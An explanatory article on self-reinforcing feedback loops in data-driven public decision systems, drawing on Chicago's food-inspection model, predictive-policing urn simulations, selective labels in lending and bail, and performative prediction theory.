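# Self-reinforcing feedback loops in learned decision systems that govern public outcomes

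## How a decision system comes to learn from its own effects

Public bodies use systems that learn from data to decide where to send inspectors, whose tax return to audit, which patient to treat and which student to help. A decision system consists of a model that turns data about people or places into decisions, and the rule and staff that carry them out. A feedback loop occurs when the system's decisions change the data it later learns from. These loops matter in government because officials often judge a system by the same data that train it. The system's decisions can then improve the figures while the people it affects fare no better, or worse.

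### One loop, part by part

Chicago has about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food businesses, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. Around 15% of inspections find at least one critical violation, usually food held at the wrong temperature. In 2015 the health department began using a statistical model to send inspectors to likely violators first. City analysts tested the model on two months of past inspections. If inspectors had followed its order, they would have caught 69% of the violators in the first half of their visits instead of 55%, and would have reached violators about a week earlier on average.

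*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) analyzes a system whose parts recur in most others. The system starts with a sample of people or places, in this case the businesses due for a routine visit. The city describes each business by its features, the facts that the model takes as input: past violations, time since the last inspection, the day's temperature, nearby burglaries and which group of inspectors dealt with the business. The inspector group has the largest weights. The model uses these features to compute a prediction, the probability that the visit will end in a critical citation. A manager considers the predictions alongside other knowledge and makes the decision, a schedule of visits. Each visit produces a recorded outcome. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is its label. Chicago's label is whether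 the inspector cited at least one of 14 critical violations.

Retraining closes the loop by fitting the model again on data gathered while the previous version was in use. Suppose Chicago retrains its model on citations that inspectors issued while following the model's schedule. Kannan and colleagues warned that an inspector who sees a restaurant near the top of the list may guess that it was flagged and may judge it more strictly. The resulting citation goes into the record, and the next model gives similar restaurants a higher score. Kannan and colleagues thought this risk was fairly low in Chicago, because the model only sets the order of visits and every business still gets inspected. Chicago therefore illustrates the parts of a feedback loop, but it isn't a documented case of a runaway one.

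### Five places where a decision can feed back

The effects of a decision can feed back into the system at several points. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the loops in them by which part of the system the decision changes.

- A sampling loop changes who enters the system. If a public university admits few applicants from one group, members of that group may stop applying, and the next model has even fewer of them to learn from.
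- An individual loop changes the people or places themselves. When inspectors can't cover every site, incidents may fall at the sites they visit and rise at the ones they neglect.
- A feature loop changes the description of a case and leaves the case as it was. Chicago's model takes past critical citations as an input, so one strict visit raises a restaurant's next score even if its kitchen is no dirtier than the one next door.
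- A model loop changes which cases reach the training data, as when police record crime only in the neighbourhoods they patrol.
- An outcome loop changes the result before anyone records it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a hospital model that predicts death. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient dies, and the death enters the data as a correct prediction.

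One system can contain several of these loops at once, and individual loops are often hard to tell from feature loops. A student who takes coaching for an entrance exam, for example, may become better prepared or may only score higher. Pagan and colleagues concede that much of the literature doesn't distinguish the two. The distinction matters for repair because better measurement can undo a feature loop but not an individual loop, where accurate data describe a person whom earlier decisions have already put at a disadvantage.

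People may also create a feedback loop on purpose. A patient who learns that "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care might exaggerate symptoms at discharge, as Fybish and Susnjak point out.

### Loops that grow and loops that shrink

A feedback loop is self-reinforcing if it enlarges the initial tendency and self-correcting if it shrinks that tendency. Engineers call these "positive" and "negative" feedback, but many people outside engineering take those words to mean good and bad.

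An invented example shows both kinds. In one district, 10% of restaurants would earn a critical citation if the city had no model. The first model is slightly off and predicts 12%. The city acts on that prediction, records a citation rate, and fits the next model to the recorded rate. Write $p_t$ for the prediction in round $t$ and $r_t$ for the recorded rate, both in percent:

$$r_t = 10 + k\,(p_t - 10), \qquad p_{t+1} = r_t$$

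The number $k$ measures the strength and direction of the response. For example, $k$ might be 1.5 in a city whose inspectors cite more readily where they expect trouble, and $-0.5$ in a city whose inspectors advise the places they expect to fail, so that owners clean up.

| Round | Predicted ($k = 1.5$) | Recorded ($k = 1.5$) | Predicted ($k = -0.5$) | Recorded ($k = -0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
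| 1 | 12% | 13% | 12% | 9% |
| 2 | 13% | 14.5% | 9% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 16.75% | 10.5% | 9.75% |

With $k = 1.5$, an error of 2 points grows to 6.75 points after three rounds, even though no kitchen has become dirtier. The recorded rate is also higher than the prediction every time, so an analyst who looked only at the data would conclude that the model's predictions had been too low. With $k = -0.5$, the error shrinks to a quarter of a point over the same three rounds, but the first round looks like a bad miss (12% predicted, 9% recorded) because the visits worked.

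After $n$ rounds the deviation is $2k^n$, which grows in size if $|k| > 1$ and dies out if $|k| < 1$, whatever the sign of $k$. With $k = -1.5$, for example, the recorded rate goes to 7%, then 14.5%, then 3.25%, swinging wider each time. Pagan and colleagues likewise note that negative feedback doesn't guarantee stability and that positive feedback can level off once something saturates (a citation rate can't pass 100%, for instance).

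They also simulated an online recommender with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. In one run, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. After 10,000 steps, the second group had fallen from 504 members to 89. In another run, the system initially underestimated one group's interests, but a feature loop removed that error because new clicks kept correcting its data. The researchers chose the assumptions behind each run, so the simulations show that loops can worsen or correct disparities between groups, but not how often either happens in real public systems.

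### From prophecy to hidden feedback loops

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that any forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it described, and that economic forecasting was therefore impossible with the tools of theory and statistics alone (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that this was too pessimistic, as did Herbert Simon, who had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek (*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, 2025). Let the forecast and the outcome both run from 0 to 1, and plot the outcome that each forecast would cause. If the curve has no jumps, it must at some point meet the diagonal on which outcome and forecast are equal. The forecast at that point comes true after publication, though the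 outcome may be one that nobody wants.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described a false belief that prompts behaviour which then makes it true. His parable is a solvent bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour of insolvency. He applied the idea mainly to race. White union members kept Black workers out because they saw them as strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many of those workers with few ways to get a job except strikebreaking. Strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in the industries whose unions later admitted them. Merton added that "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this mistake part of the definition, which requires that the belief produce the outcome and that at least some of the people involved think the belief merely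 reflected it. His test is whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome.

The phrase "hidden feedback loops" comes from software engineering. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which drew on experience at Google, distinguished direct loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world, and neither team may know about it. Both are harder to notice when they work slowly, for example because the operator seldom updates the model. Data sharing between public agencies makes such links easy to create. Chicago's restaurant model uses local burglary counts as an input, so a change in how police record burglaries would affect food inspections, though only slightly because that input has a small weight.

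*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) models repeated retraining as a sequence of probability distributions. It associates a positive loop with heavy use of predictions and close adherence to them, and in the model such a loop drives prediction errors towards zero. Errors also fall when a model is improving, so anyone who evaluates a system by its error may mistake a feedback loop for improvement.

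### Self-approval

Self-approval occurs when the success measure a system learns from rises because the system influenced that measure, not because outcomes improved. Merton's prophet is a human example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a related distinction between two ways a predictive model can score well. Learning fits the model to the world as it is, while steering pushes the world towards a state that is easier to predict.

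Some made-up numbers show how to separate the two parts of a rise in the citation rate. In the first year, inspectors cite 15 of every 100 restaurants they visit early in the cycle. In the second year, using the model, they cite 20 of every 100. Suppose that inspectors who applied the first year's standard, and didn't know which restaurants the model had flagged, would have cited 16 of the second year's hundred. Then one point of the rise comes from better targeting and four come from self-approval. The 16 is hard to obtain because nobody observes it unless the city arranges such visits.

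The real Chicago data leave this gap. Kannan and colleagues compared inspections before and after January 2015. They reasoned that if the model helped the city catch problems sooner, visits prompted by complaints should turn up no more violations than before. But citation rates rose in both routine and complaint visits. Health department staff said that changes to the programme, made after feedback from the state, could explain the rise. That may well be right, and if so, the model didn't cause it. A higher citation rate is ambiguous in any case, because the city sends inspectors to find violations but wants inspections to reduce them.

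A decision system's success can be measured by recorded outcomes, people's approval or the system's own evaluation, and each measure can be influenced in a different way. Recorded outcomes, such as citations, arrests or deaths, shift when decisions change what happens or what staff write down. Approval, in the form of ratings, votes or an absence of complaints, shifts when a system changes what people know or expect. In self-evaluation, a model scores outputs and the score becomes the reward in training, and that score can rise without any change in the world. The next three sections cover recorded outcomes, followed by one section on approval and one on self-evaluation.

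### What people want, what they say and what the city records

A stakeholder is anyone whose interests a decision affects, whether or not they use the system. The stakeholders in a restaurant inspection include diners, owners, kitchen staff and neighbours. In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) studied the Chicago model from the diners' side and counted only the people who live near each restaurant, which they call "a rough approximation at best".

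Diners want to avoid falling ill, but the complaints they make to the city can be skewed. Kannan and colleagues cite research from elsewhere that found residents were more likely to report food poisoning from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food. Chicago left complaint visits out of its training data to avoid this kind of bias. The city instead records citations as a proxy for illness, a stand-in used because illness itself is hard to measure. Evidence on how well inspection results track illness is mixed. Singh and colleagues report that an early study in the Seattle area found more outbreaks at restaurants with poor inspection scores, while one in Miami-Dade County found no correlation.

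Whether a violation is cited also depends heavily on the inspector. Chicago's strictest group of inspectors cited critical violations in 41% of visits and the most lenient group in 2.5%. The gap was just as wide among restaurants that more than one group had visited, so it comes from the inspectors, not the kitchens. A low rate doesn't prove negligence, since some inspectors may prefer to teach the staff and fix the problem on the spot. In the city's model, a link to the strictest group multiplied the predicted odds of a violation by about 4.7.

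*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a better-known case from health care, in which a widely used algorithm for finding high-need patients used health costs as a proxy for health needs. As a result, fewer Black patients received the support they needed.

A system that optimises a proxy can override what stakeholders want without anyone having decided that it should. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a hypothetical city platform that coordinates traffic, energy, policing and budgets. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, and patrols go where earlier patrols recorded incidents. No single decision is clearly wrong, so an official who reviews them one at a time would approve each one.

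Santoro's city is hypothetical, but Singh and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern when they replayed Chicago's inspections in the model's order. The schedule put the strict inspectors' visits first, and those inspectors worked mostly in the north and centre of the city. In two of the nine regions, critical violations were found at least ten days later than the citywide average, whereas under the original schedule every region had been close to average. Nothing suggests that anyone at the health department intended these delays. Removing the inspector variable from the model and refitting it didn't solve the problem, because other features correlate with it. Keeping the model and sorting each inspector group's visits separately worked much better, though violations were then found somewhat later overall.

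## Learning only from the cases the system chose to look at

Chicago's inspectors eventually visit every restaurant, whatever the model predicts. Most public agencies can't check every case. Police record drug dealing on the streets they patrol, a tax authority learns about evasion from the returns it audits, and a court learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if a judge releases that person first. Statisticians call these data selective labels, meaning outcomes recorded only for the cases on which the system acted. An agency that retrains its model on such data is using a sample that the previous model selected. Pagan and colleagues classify this as a model loop, and much of the research on it concerns police patrols.

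### One officer and two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer who patrols either district A or district B each day. An urn holds one ball for every crime on record, red for A and black for B. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

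Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 black ones. The officer goes to A on 60% of days and so, on average, makes 60% of the discoveries there. The new records match the old belief. They would have matched it just as well if the belief had been 90% or 20%, so nothing in the data pulls the share towards the correct 50%. Early discoveries push it around by chance, each one tilting later draws, until the urn is so full that another ball hardly matters. The share $x_A$ of red balls then settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts $n_A$ and $n_B$:

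$$x_A \to \mathrm{Beta}(n_A, n_B), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B}$$

The crime rate affects only how fast the urn fills, so it doesn't appear in the formula. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. If it starts with 6 and 4, the split averages 60% with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With 600 and 400, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points, so a department with a large archive is more likely to stay close to its old pattern than one with few records. An officer who chose a district each morning by tossing a fair coin would have learned that the two had equal crime rates.

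Now let a visit to A turn up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If $x$ is B's current share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

$$\frac{0.11\,x}{0.11\,x + 0.10\,(1-x)}$$

which is larger than $x$ whenever $x$ lies between 0 and 1. From an even split, the next ball is black with probability 52.4%, which is exactly B's share of the crime. But the urn doesn't stop there. Once B holds 52.4% of the balls, the next one is black with probability 54.8%, and so on up. The share can rest only at 0 or 1, and only 1 is stable, so in the limit B gets every patrol. The urn counts B's extra crime twice, once when the officer finds it and again when earlier finds send the officer back.

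Whether this is a failure depends partly on the goal. Ensign and colleagues want each district to get police in proportion to its crime, which would give B 52.4% of the patrols. A chief who wanted as many discoveries as possible would send everyone to B. Even that chief would have a problem, because the department would stop learning about A and wouldn't notice if the crime rate there doubled.

No real department would reach this limit with rates so close together. In the basic urn, A's count grows roughly as B's count raised to the power 10/11. B's count would have to grow about 31 billion times over for patrols to move from an even split to nine in ten for B. Over any realistic period, the starting data determine the split between nearly equal districts, just as they do when the rates are equal. The runaway needs a larger gap in crime rates or a system that discards old records, which keeps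 the urn small and gives each new ball more influence.

### Oakland's numbers, and what residents' reports change

Ensign and colleagues' main simulation uses drug-crime records and estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). The district with the most past incidents started with 609 balls, the runner-up with 379 and a randomly chosen district with 7. The estimated true rates were much closer, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents of drug use a day. If patrols were proportional to these rates, the top district would get 56.7% of them when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with the random district. Each ball had a 1% chance of being removed every day, to mimic software that trains only on recent data. Over 1,000 simulated days, both pairings converged on sending 100% of patrols to the top district.

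That version counts only discovered incidents. Residents also report crime, and they do so from districts that no officer has visited. Let $w$ be the weight of a reported incident and $1-w$ the weight of a discovered one, and suppose that both follow the true crime rate $\lambda$. On a day when the officer visits B, B adds $\lambda_B$ to the urn on average, and on other days it adds $w\lambda_B$. B's share settles where it equals B's share of the new balls:

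$$x = \frac{\lambda_B\,[x + w(1-x)]}{\lambda_B\,[x + w(1-x)] + \lambda_A\,[(1-x) + wx]}$$

For the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, this gives:

| Weight on residents' reports | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 62.4% |
| 0.25 | 55.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.6% |
| 1 | 52.4% (correct) |

Giving reports even a small weight keeps the system from sending every patrol to one district, but the top district still gets too many, especially when crime rates differ more. With equal weights, the same equation sends 59.9% of Oakland's patrols to the top district instead of 56.7%, and 65.9% instead of 61.0% when the rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that reports reduce the problem without removing it, though the remaining error of three to five percentage points is much smaller than in a runaway, where one district gets 100% of patrols.

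They also simulated the published algorithm of PredPol, a company whose software was in use in almost sixty American cities by 2015. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes, so each one temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby. It still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data contained many reports. All of these results assume that residents of every district report the same fraction of crimes, but reporting rates differ between districts.

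### Correcting for where the police looked

Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy in which the department discards some records. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the department discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. Suppose a visit to either district turns up a crime 10% of the time. Over 1,000 days, 900 visits to A yield 90 crimes and 100 visits to B yield 10. The department keeps 9 records from each, so the urn correctly shows the districts as equal.

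The chance that a day adds a ball for A is now $x_A \lambda_A x_B$, and for B it is $x_B \lambda_B x_A$. Both contain the product $x_A x_B$, which cancels when we divide one by the other, so the ratio of the two chances equals the ratio of the true crime rates, $\lambda_A / \lambda_B$.

Discarding 82 of 100 records is wasteful. The department could instead keep them all and divide each by the probability that an officer was there to make it. Then A's 90 crimes count as $90/0.9 = 100$ and B's 10 count as $10/0.1 = 100$. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which survey statisticians have used since 1952 for samples in which some people are likelier to appear than others:

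$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome of case $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the sample includes it. A case with a one-in-ten chance of inclusion counts as ten cases. On average the estimate equals the true total, because each case contributes $y_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$.

For this weighting to work, the department has to know each district's real probability of being patrolled, taking into account how often officers ignore the map. Every district needs some chance of a visit, because weighting can't make up for a complete lack of records. Officers must also find the same share of crime wherever they go. If they search harder in places the software flagged, the data will show more crime there even if there isn't more. The estimate also becomes noisy when a probability is small, because a single discovery in a district that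 gets 1% of the patrols counts a hundred times.

The requirement that every district have some chance of a visit is hard to meet in practice. The urn chooses a district by lottery, but *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied an agency where PredPol picked the 24 highest-scoring boxes in each district for each shift and sent officers to those. Every other box had no chance of a directed patrol on that shift, although the list changed between shifts. A department that wanted usable probabilities would have to send some patrols at random.

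The correction is easy to install because it can run outside the prediction software. Ensign and colleagues didn't change PredPol's code, but filtered the discovered crimes before they went into it. They didn't filter residents' reports, because those don't depend on where the officer went. Over 300 simulated years, the ordinary version swung widely without settling on the right shares, while the filtered version fluctuated noisily around them. They warn that the fix may fail if reports and discoveries don't follow true crime rates.

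### How well police records reflect crime

Lum and Isaac compared Oakland's police records with an independent estimate of where drug users lived. They based the estimate on a national health survey and a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly through the population, but police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the 2011 records. Patrolling the places it flagged would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. When they assumed that every targeted patrol raised recorded crime by 20%, the algorithm's predictions became more and more concentrated in the places it had already flagged.

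The comparison shows that Oakland's drug records were a poor guide to drug use, but it is weaker evidence about any deployed system. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, pointed out that the study involved no actual PredPol predictions, and the 20% was an assumption. PredPol has also said that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, which answers the point about arrests but not the one about drugs.

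For burglary and assault, the question is whether victims report equally often everywhere. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) used a survey of about 10,000 Bogotá residents, in which the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across 19 districts. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, deleted the crimes that victims wouldn't have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's to pick the 50 riskiest square-kilometre cells each day.

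In Usaquén, the district with the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate, the model picked only 20% as many hotspots as there were in the true crime data. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it picked 126%. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a cell in Kennedy to be picked as a hotspot. A simple moving average gave similar results, so the problem came from the data rather than PredPol's method.

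Akpinar and colleagues then divided each prediction by the district's reporting rate, applying the Horvitz-Thompson idea to victims instead of patrols. This brought the number of hotspots in each district closer to the truth, but the model often placed them in the wrong cells within the district. Correcting their placement would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. The simulation contains no patrols, so it demonstrates skewed input but not a feedback loop. It also doesn't predict who loses out in other cities. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings.

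An easier check is to compare areas with one another. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method that groups areas with similar crime patterns and flags any whose reporting looks unusual for its group. An auditor can use this to decide where to look, but it doesn't estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

### Whether patrols create the records that attract them

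Victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and police on the scene report about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hotspot patrols led to four arrests. A feedback loop that depends on crimes officers discover themselves therefore gets very little data there.

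The feedback loop has much more scope when hardly anyone but the police observes the offence, as with drugs or smuggling. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes software that the US Border Patrol uses to scan licence-plate data and flag drivers whose routes look suspicious, so that officers will stop them. If the agency retrained such software only on the results of those stops, it would learn only from drivers it had flagged, as in the urn model without residents' reports.

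A randomised trial in Los Angeles tested whether software changed who got arrested. Each day between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in the participating police divisions received a map of twenty boxes, each 500 feet on a side. Either an algorithm or a police analyst chose the boxes, and officers didn't know which. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

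This is good evidence that, for these crimes, the algorithm didn't make the racial pattern of arrests much worse than an analyst would have. It can't show that the pattern was fair to begin with, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, and they had no data on stops that ended without an arrest. The design was also badly suited to finding a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division, and both the algorithm and the analyst could use crimes recorded on either kind of day for later maps, so a loop would have affected both sides of the comparison. The Markup adds that PredPol's founders ran the study.

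Jabri came closer to measuring the loop. In November 2019, a large American police agency added two types of burglary to PredPol's inputs. The software kept computing boxes from the old inputs without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw with similar ones that they didn't. Directed patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. Weaker evidence suggested that they increased recorded traffic incidents.

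Whether the loop corrects or reinforces itself therefore depends on the kind of crime that goes into the model. For serious crime it corrects itself, because patrols reduce the count that led the software to send them. For traffic offences it would probably reinforce itself, although this agency didn't feed those into the software. Racial disparities grew in both categories, as traffic arrests of Black people appeared to rise and arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell. So choosing the inputs carefully can prevent a runaway feedback loop without making the policing even-handed.

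The usual alternative to prediction software is hot spots policing, in which a department sends officers wherever recent crime was densest. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) replayed 300 days of Baltimore's recorded crime under both methods in eight settings. Patrols became more concentrated over time under both. PredPol, the prediction software, detected the most crime in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. The researchers conclude that PredPol's bias nevertheless grew faster and might end up worse, but in most settings the racial gap changed fastest under a simple density map built from one month of data. In some runs the feedback loop sent extra police to white neighbourhoods. The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crime there is and gives every neighbourhood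 the same reporting rate, so it leaves out the distortion found in Bogotá.

None of this work follows a deployed system through years of retraining, so researchers have produced the full runaway feedback loop in models but have not measured it in a city.

### Officers make the same mistake

The loop would remain if people made the decision instead of software. In *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, a preliminary draft, González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) tested officers of Colombia's national police who had long experience with crime data. Each officer saw the number of crimes reported in two fictional neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that residents report in each, and earned money for picking the one with more actual crime. For example, 120 reports at a reporting rate of 75% mean 160 crimes, while 100 reports at 50% mean 200. Officers were right 77% of the time when the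 raw reports pointed to the correct answer, but 41% of the time when they had to adjust for reporting rates, which is worse than guessing.

In another part of the experiment, sending a patrol to an area raised its reporting rate in the next round. An earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), reports that 37% of the 182 captains fell into a self-reinforcing pattern when one area also started with higher reporting rates. Some officers received advice from an algorithm that made the adjustment for them. The advice didn't improve accuracy on average, because the officers who most needed it overrode it. A department that installs a statistical correction may therefore also need to persuade its staff to follow it.

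### Applicants who never get a chance

Lending and hiring decisions also produce selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a lender that scores applicants, accepts everyone above a threshold and sees repayment outcomes only for those it accepted. The lender discovers its mistake when it accepts someone who defaults, but not when it refuses someone who would have repaid.

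Suppose a public loan fund makes ten trial loans to each type of small business and permanently stops lending to any type with a default rate above 12%. If a type's true default rate is 8%, there is still a 19% chance that two or more of its ten borrowers default and the fund wrongly excludes it. If the true rate is 20%, there is a 38% chance that no more than one borrower defaults and the fund keeps lending, but later defaults will soon reveal that error. Over time, only the wrongful refusals remain. The fund's records look excellent because they contain only the businesses it still lends to. A city that hires through a screening model has the same problem, because it observes job performance only among the people it hired.

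Horvitz-Thompson weights don't help when the lender applies a strict threshold, because they divide by each applicant's probability of acceptance, which is zero for everyone refused. For the weights to work, the lender would have to accept some low-scoring applicants at random.

Bail adds another difficulty, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. A model that predicts missed court dates or new offences learns only from defendants whom judges released, and judges may have noticed things that aren't in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, to get a single answer in such cases, an analyst must assume that people with the same recorded features have the same risk whether or not the judge released them, and that every kind of person has some chance of release.

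Without those assumptions, the analyst can only give a range. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and police rearrest 140 of them. If none of the 300 detained defendants would have reoffended, the overall rate is 14%, and if all of them would have, it is 44%. A single number would hide how much the rate depends on defendants whose outcomes the court never observed. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops this approach for rare, severe losses and ranks cases by how much the range would narrow per dollar spent on learning their outcomes.

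Police face a similar gap when they judge their own forecasts. Officers in England and Wales predict which domestic abuse cases will lead to serious further violence, but a prediction of violence may lead to protection that prevents it. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) adjusted for this in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* and still found the predictions poor, in some cases worse than chance.

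Old decisions can also influence new ones without any retraining. Some language models look up similar past cases before they approve or deny a request. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that reversing the outcomes stored with those cases lowered a DeepSeek model's agreement with human answers by about 24 percentage points, while two other models showed no such drop. An office that stores each decision as a precedent for the next could carry an early mistake into later decisions.

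### People who leave the data

People can also remove themselves from the data. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) modelled a service whose users stay or leave depending on how well it works for them. A model that minimises average error fits the largest group best. Smaller groups get worse results, more of their members leave, and the next round of training data contains fewer of them. In the recommender that Pagan and colleagues simulated, one group shrank in much the same way.

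A city's online job-matching service might gain 100 new users a month from each of two groups, with a model that makes errors on 10% of cases in one group and 30% in the other. If 80% of the well-served group stays each month, its numbers level off at 500. If only half of the other group stays, it levels off at 200. The average error would be 20% if the groups were the same size, but with 500 and 200 users it is 15.7%. The service looks more accurate by its own measure because more of the people it served badly have left, and the next model will give even less weight to people like them.

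Hashimoto and colleagues propose training the model to limit the error for the worst-served group instead of the average error. Their method can do this without knowing who belongs to which group. It protects people who are still in the data but can't bring back people who have already left.

Although people can't opt out of being policed, they can stop reporting crime. González and colleagues note that Colombians often give mistrust of the police as a reason for not reporting it. If a district gets few patrols because its residents seldom report crime, and they then see even less point in reporting it, the reports that were supposed to stabilize the urn model become part of the feedback loop.

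## Retraining on outcomes the system has changed

An outcome loop can mislead even an agency that records every outcome and so has no selective labels. If a bank expects an applicant to default and charges a high interest rate, the larger payments make a default more likely. If the applicant then defaults, the next model learns to attribute the default to the applicant rather than to the rate.

Performativity is the effect of a deployed prediction on the outcome or population it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave it the mathematical form that most later work uses.

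### A model and the data it produces

Textbook machine learning assumes one fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, $D(\theta)$, which gives the data that appear once the agency deploys a model with settings $\theta$. They assume that the same model always produces the same data. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss, a penalty for the model's error on case $z$, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

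$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error achievable once its own effects on the data are counted:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

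A model is stable if no alternative would predict better on the data that the model itself shaped. To be optimal, it must predict at least as well on that data as each alternative would on the data that the alternative would have produced.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin as their example, but a hypothetical job centre can illustrate the same effect. The centre serves two groups of equal size and gives more help to people it expects to find work. If it predicted 50% for everyone, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would find a job. Each 10-point change in a group's prediction moves its actual rate 3 points in the same direction. The first model learns rates of 60% and 40%. When the centre acts on those predictions, the rates become 63% and 37%, which the next model learns. With repeated retraining, the rates settle at 64.3% and 35.7%.

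| Model | Predicted, A | Actual, A | Predicted, B | Actual, B | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 35.7% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 25% | 32.5% | 0.2250 |

The optimal model is wrong about both groups by 7.5 points and still has the lower error. Its predictions are exaggerated, the centre acts on them, and the lopsided results are easier to predict. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the gain comes from steering rather than learning. On the data the centre already has, switching from the stable to the optimal model would raise the error by 0.0115. The switch then changes the data, which lowers the error by 0.0161, but it also leaves group B's job rate three points lower. The model is optimal only for prediction, so a job centre has little reason to want it.

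### Passing every test on its own data

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an easy way to check whether a model is stable: fit the best model to data collected under current conditions and see whether it beats the one in use. A stable model always passes, because no other model does better on those data. It would also pass on a fresh sample, however large, because that sample comes from the same population, which the model has shaped. The check therefore can't detect a model whose advantage would appear only after deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

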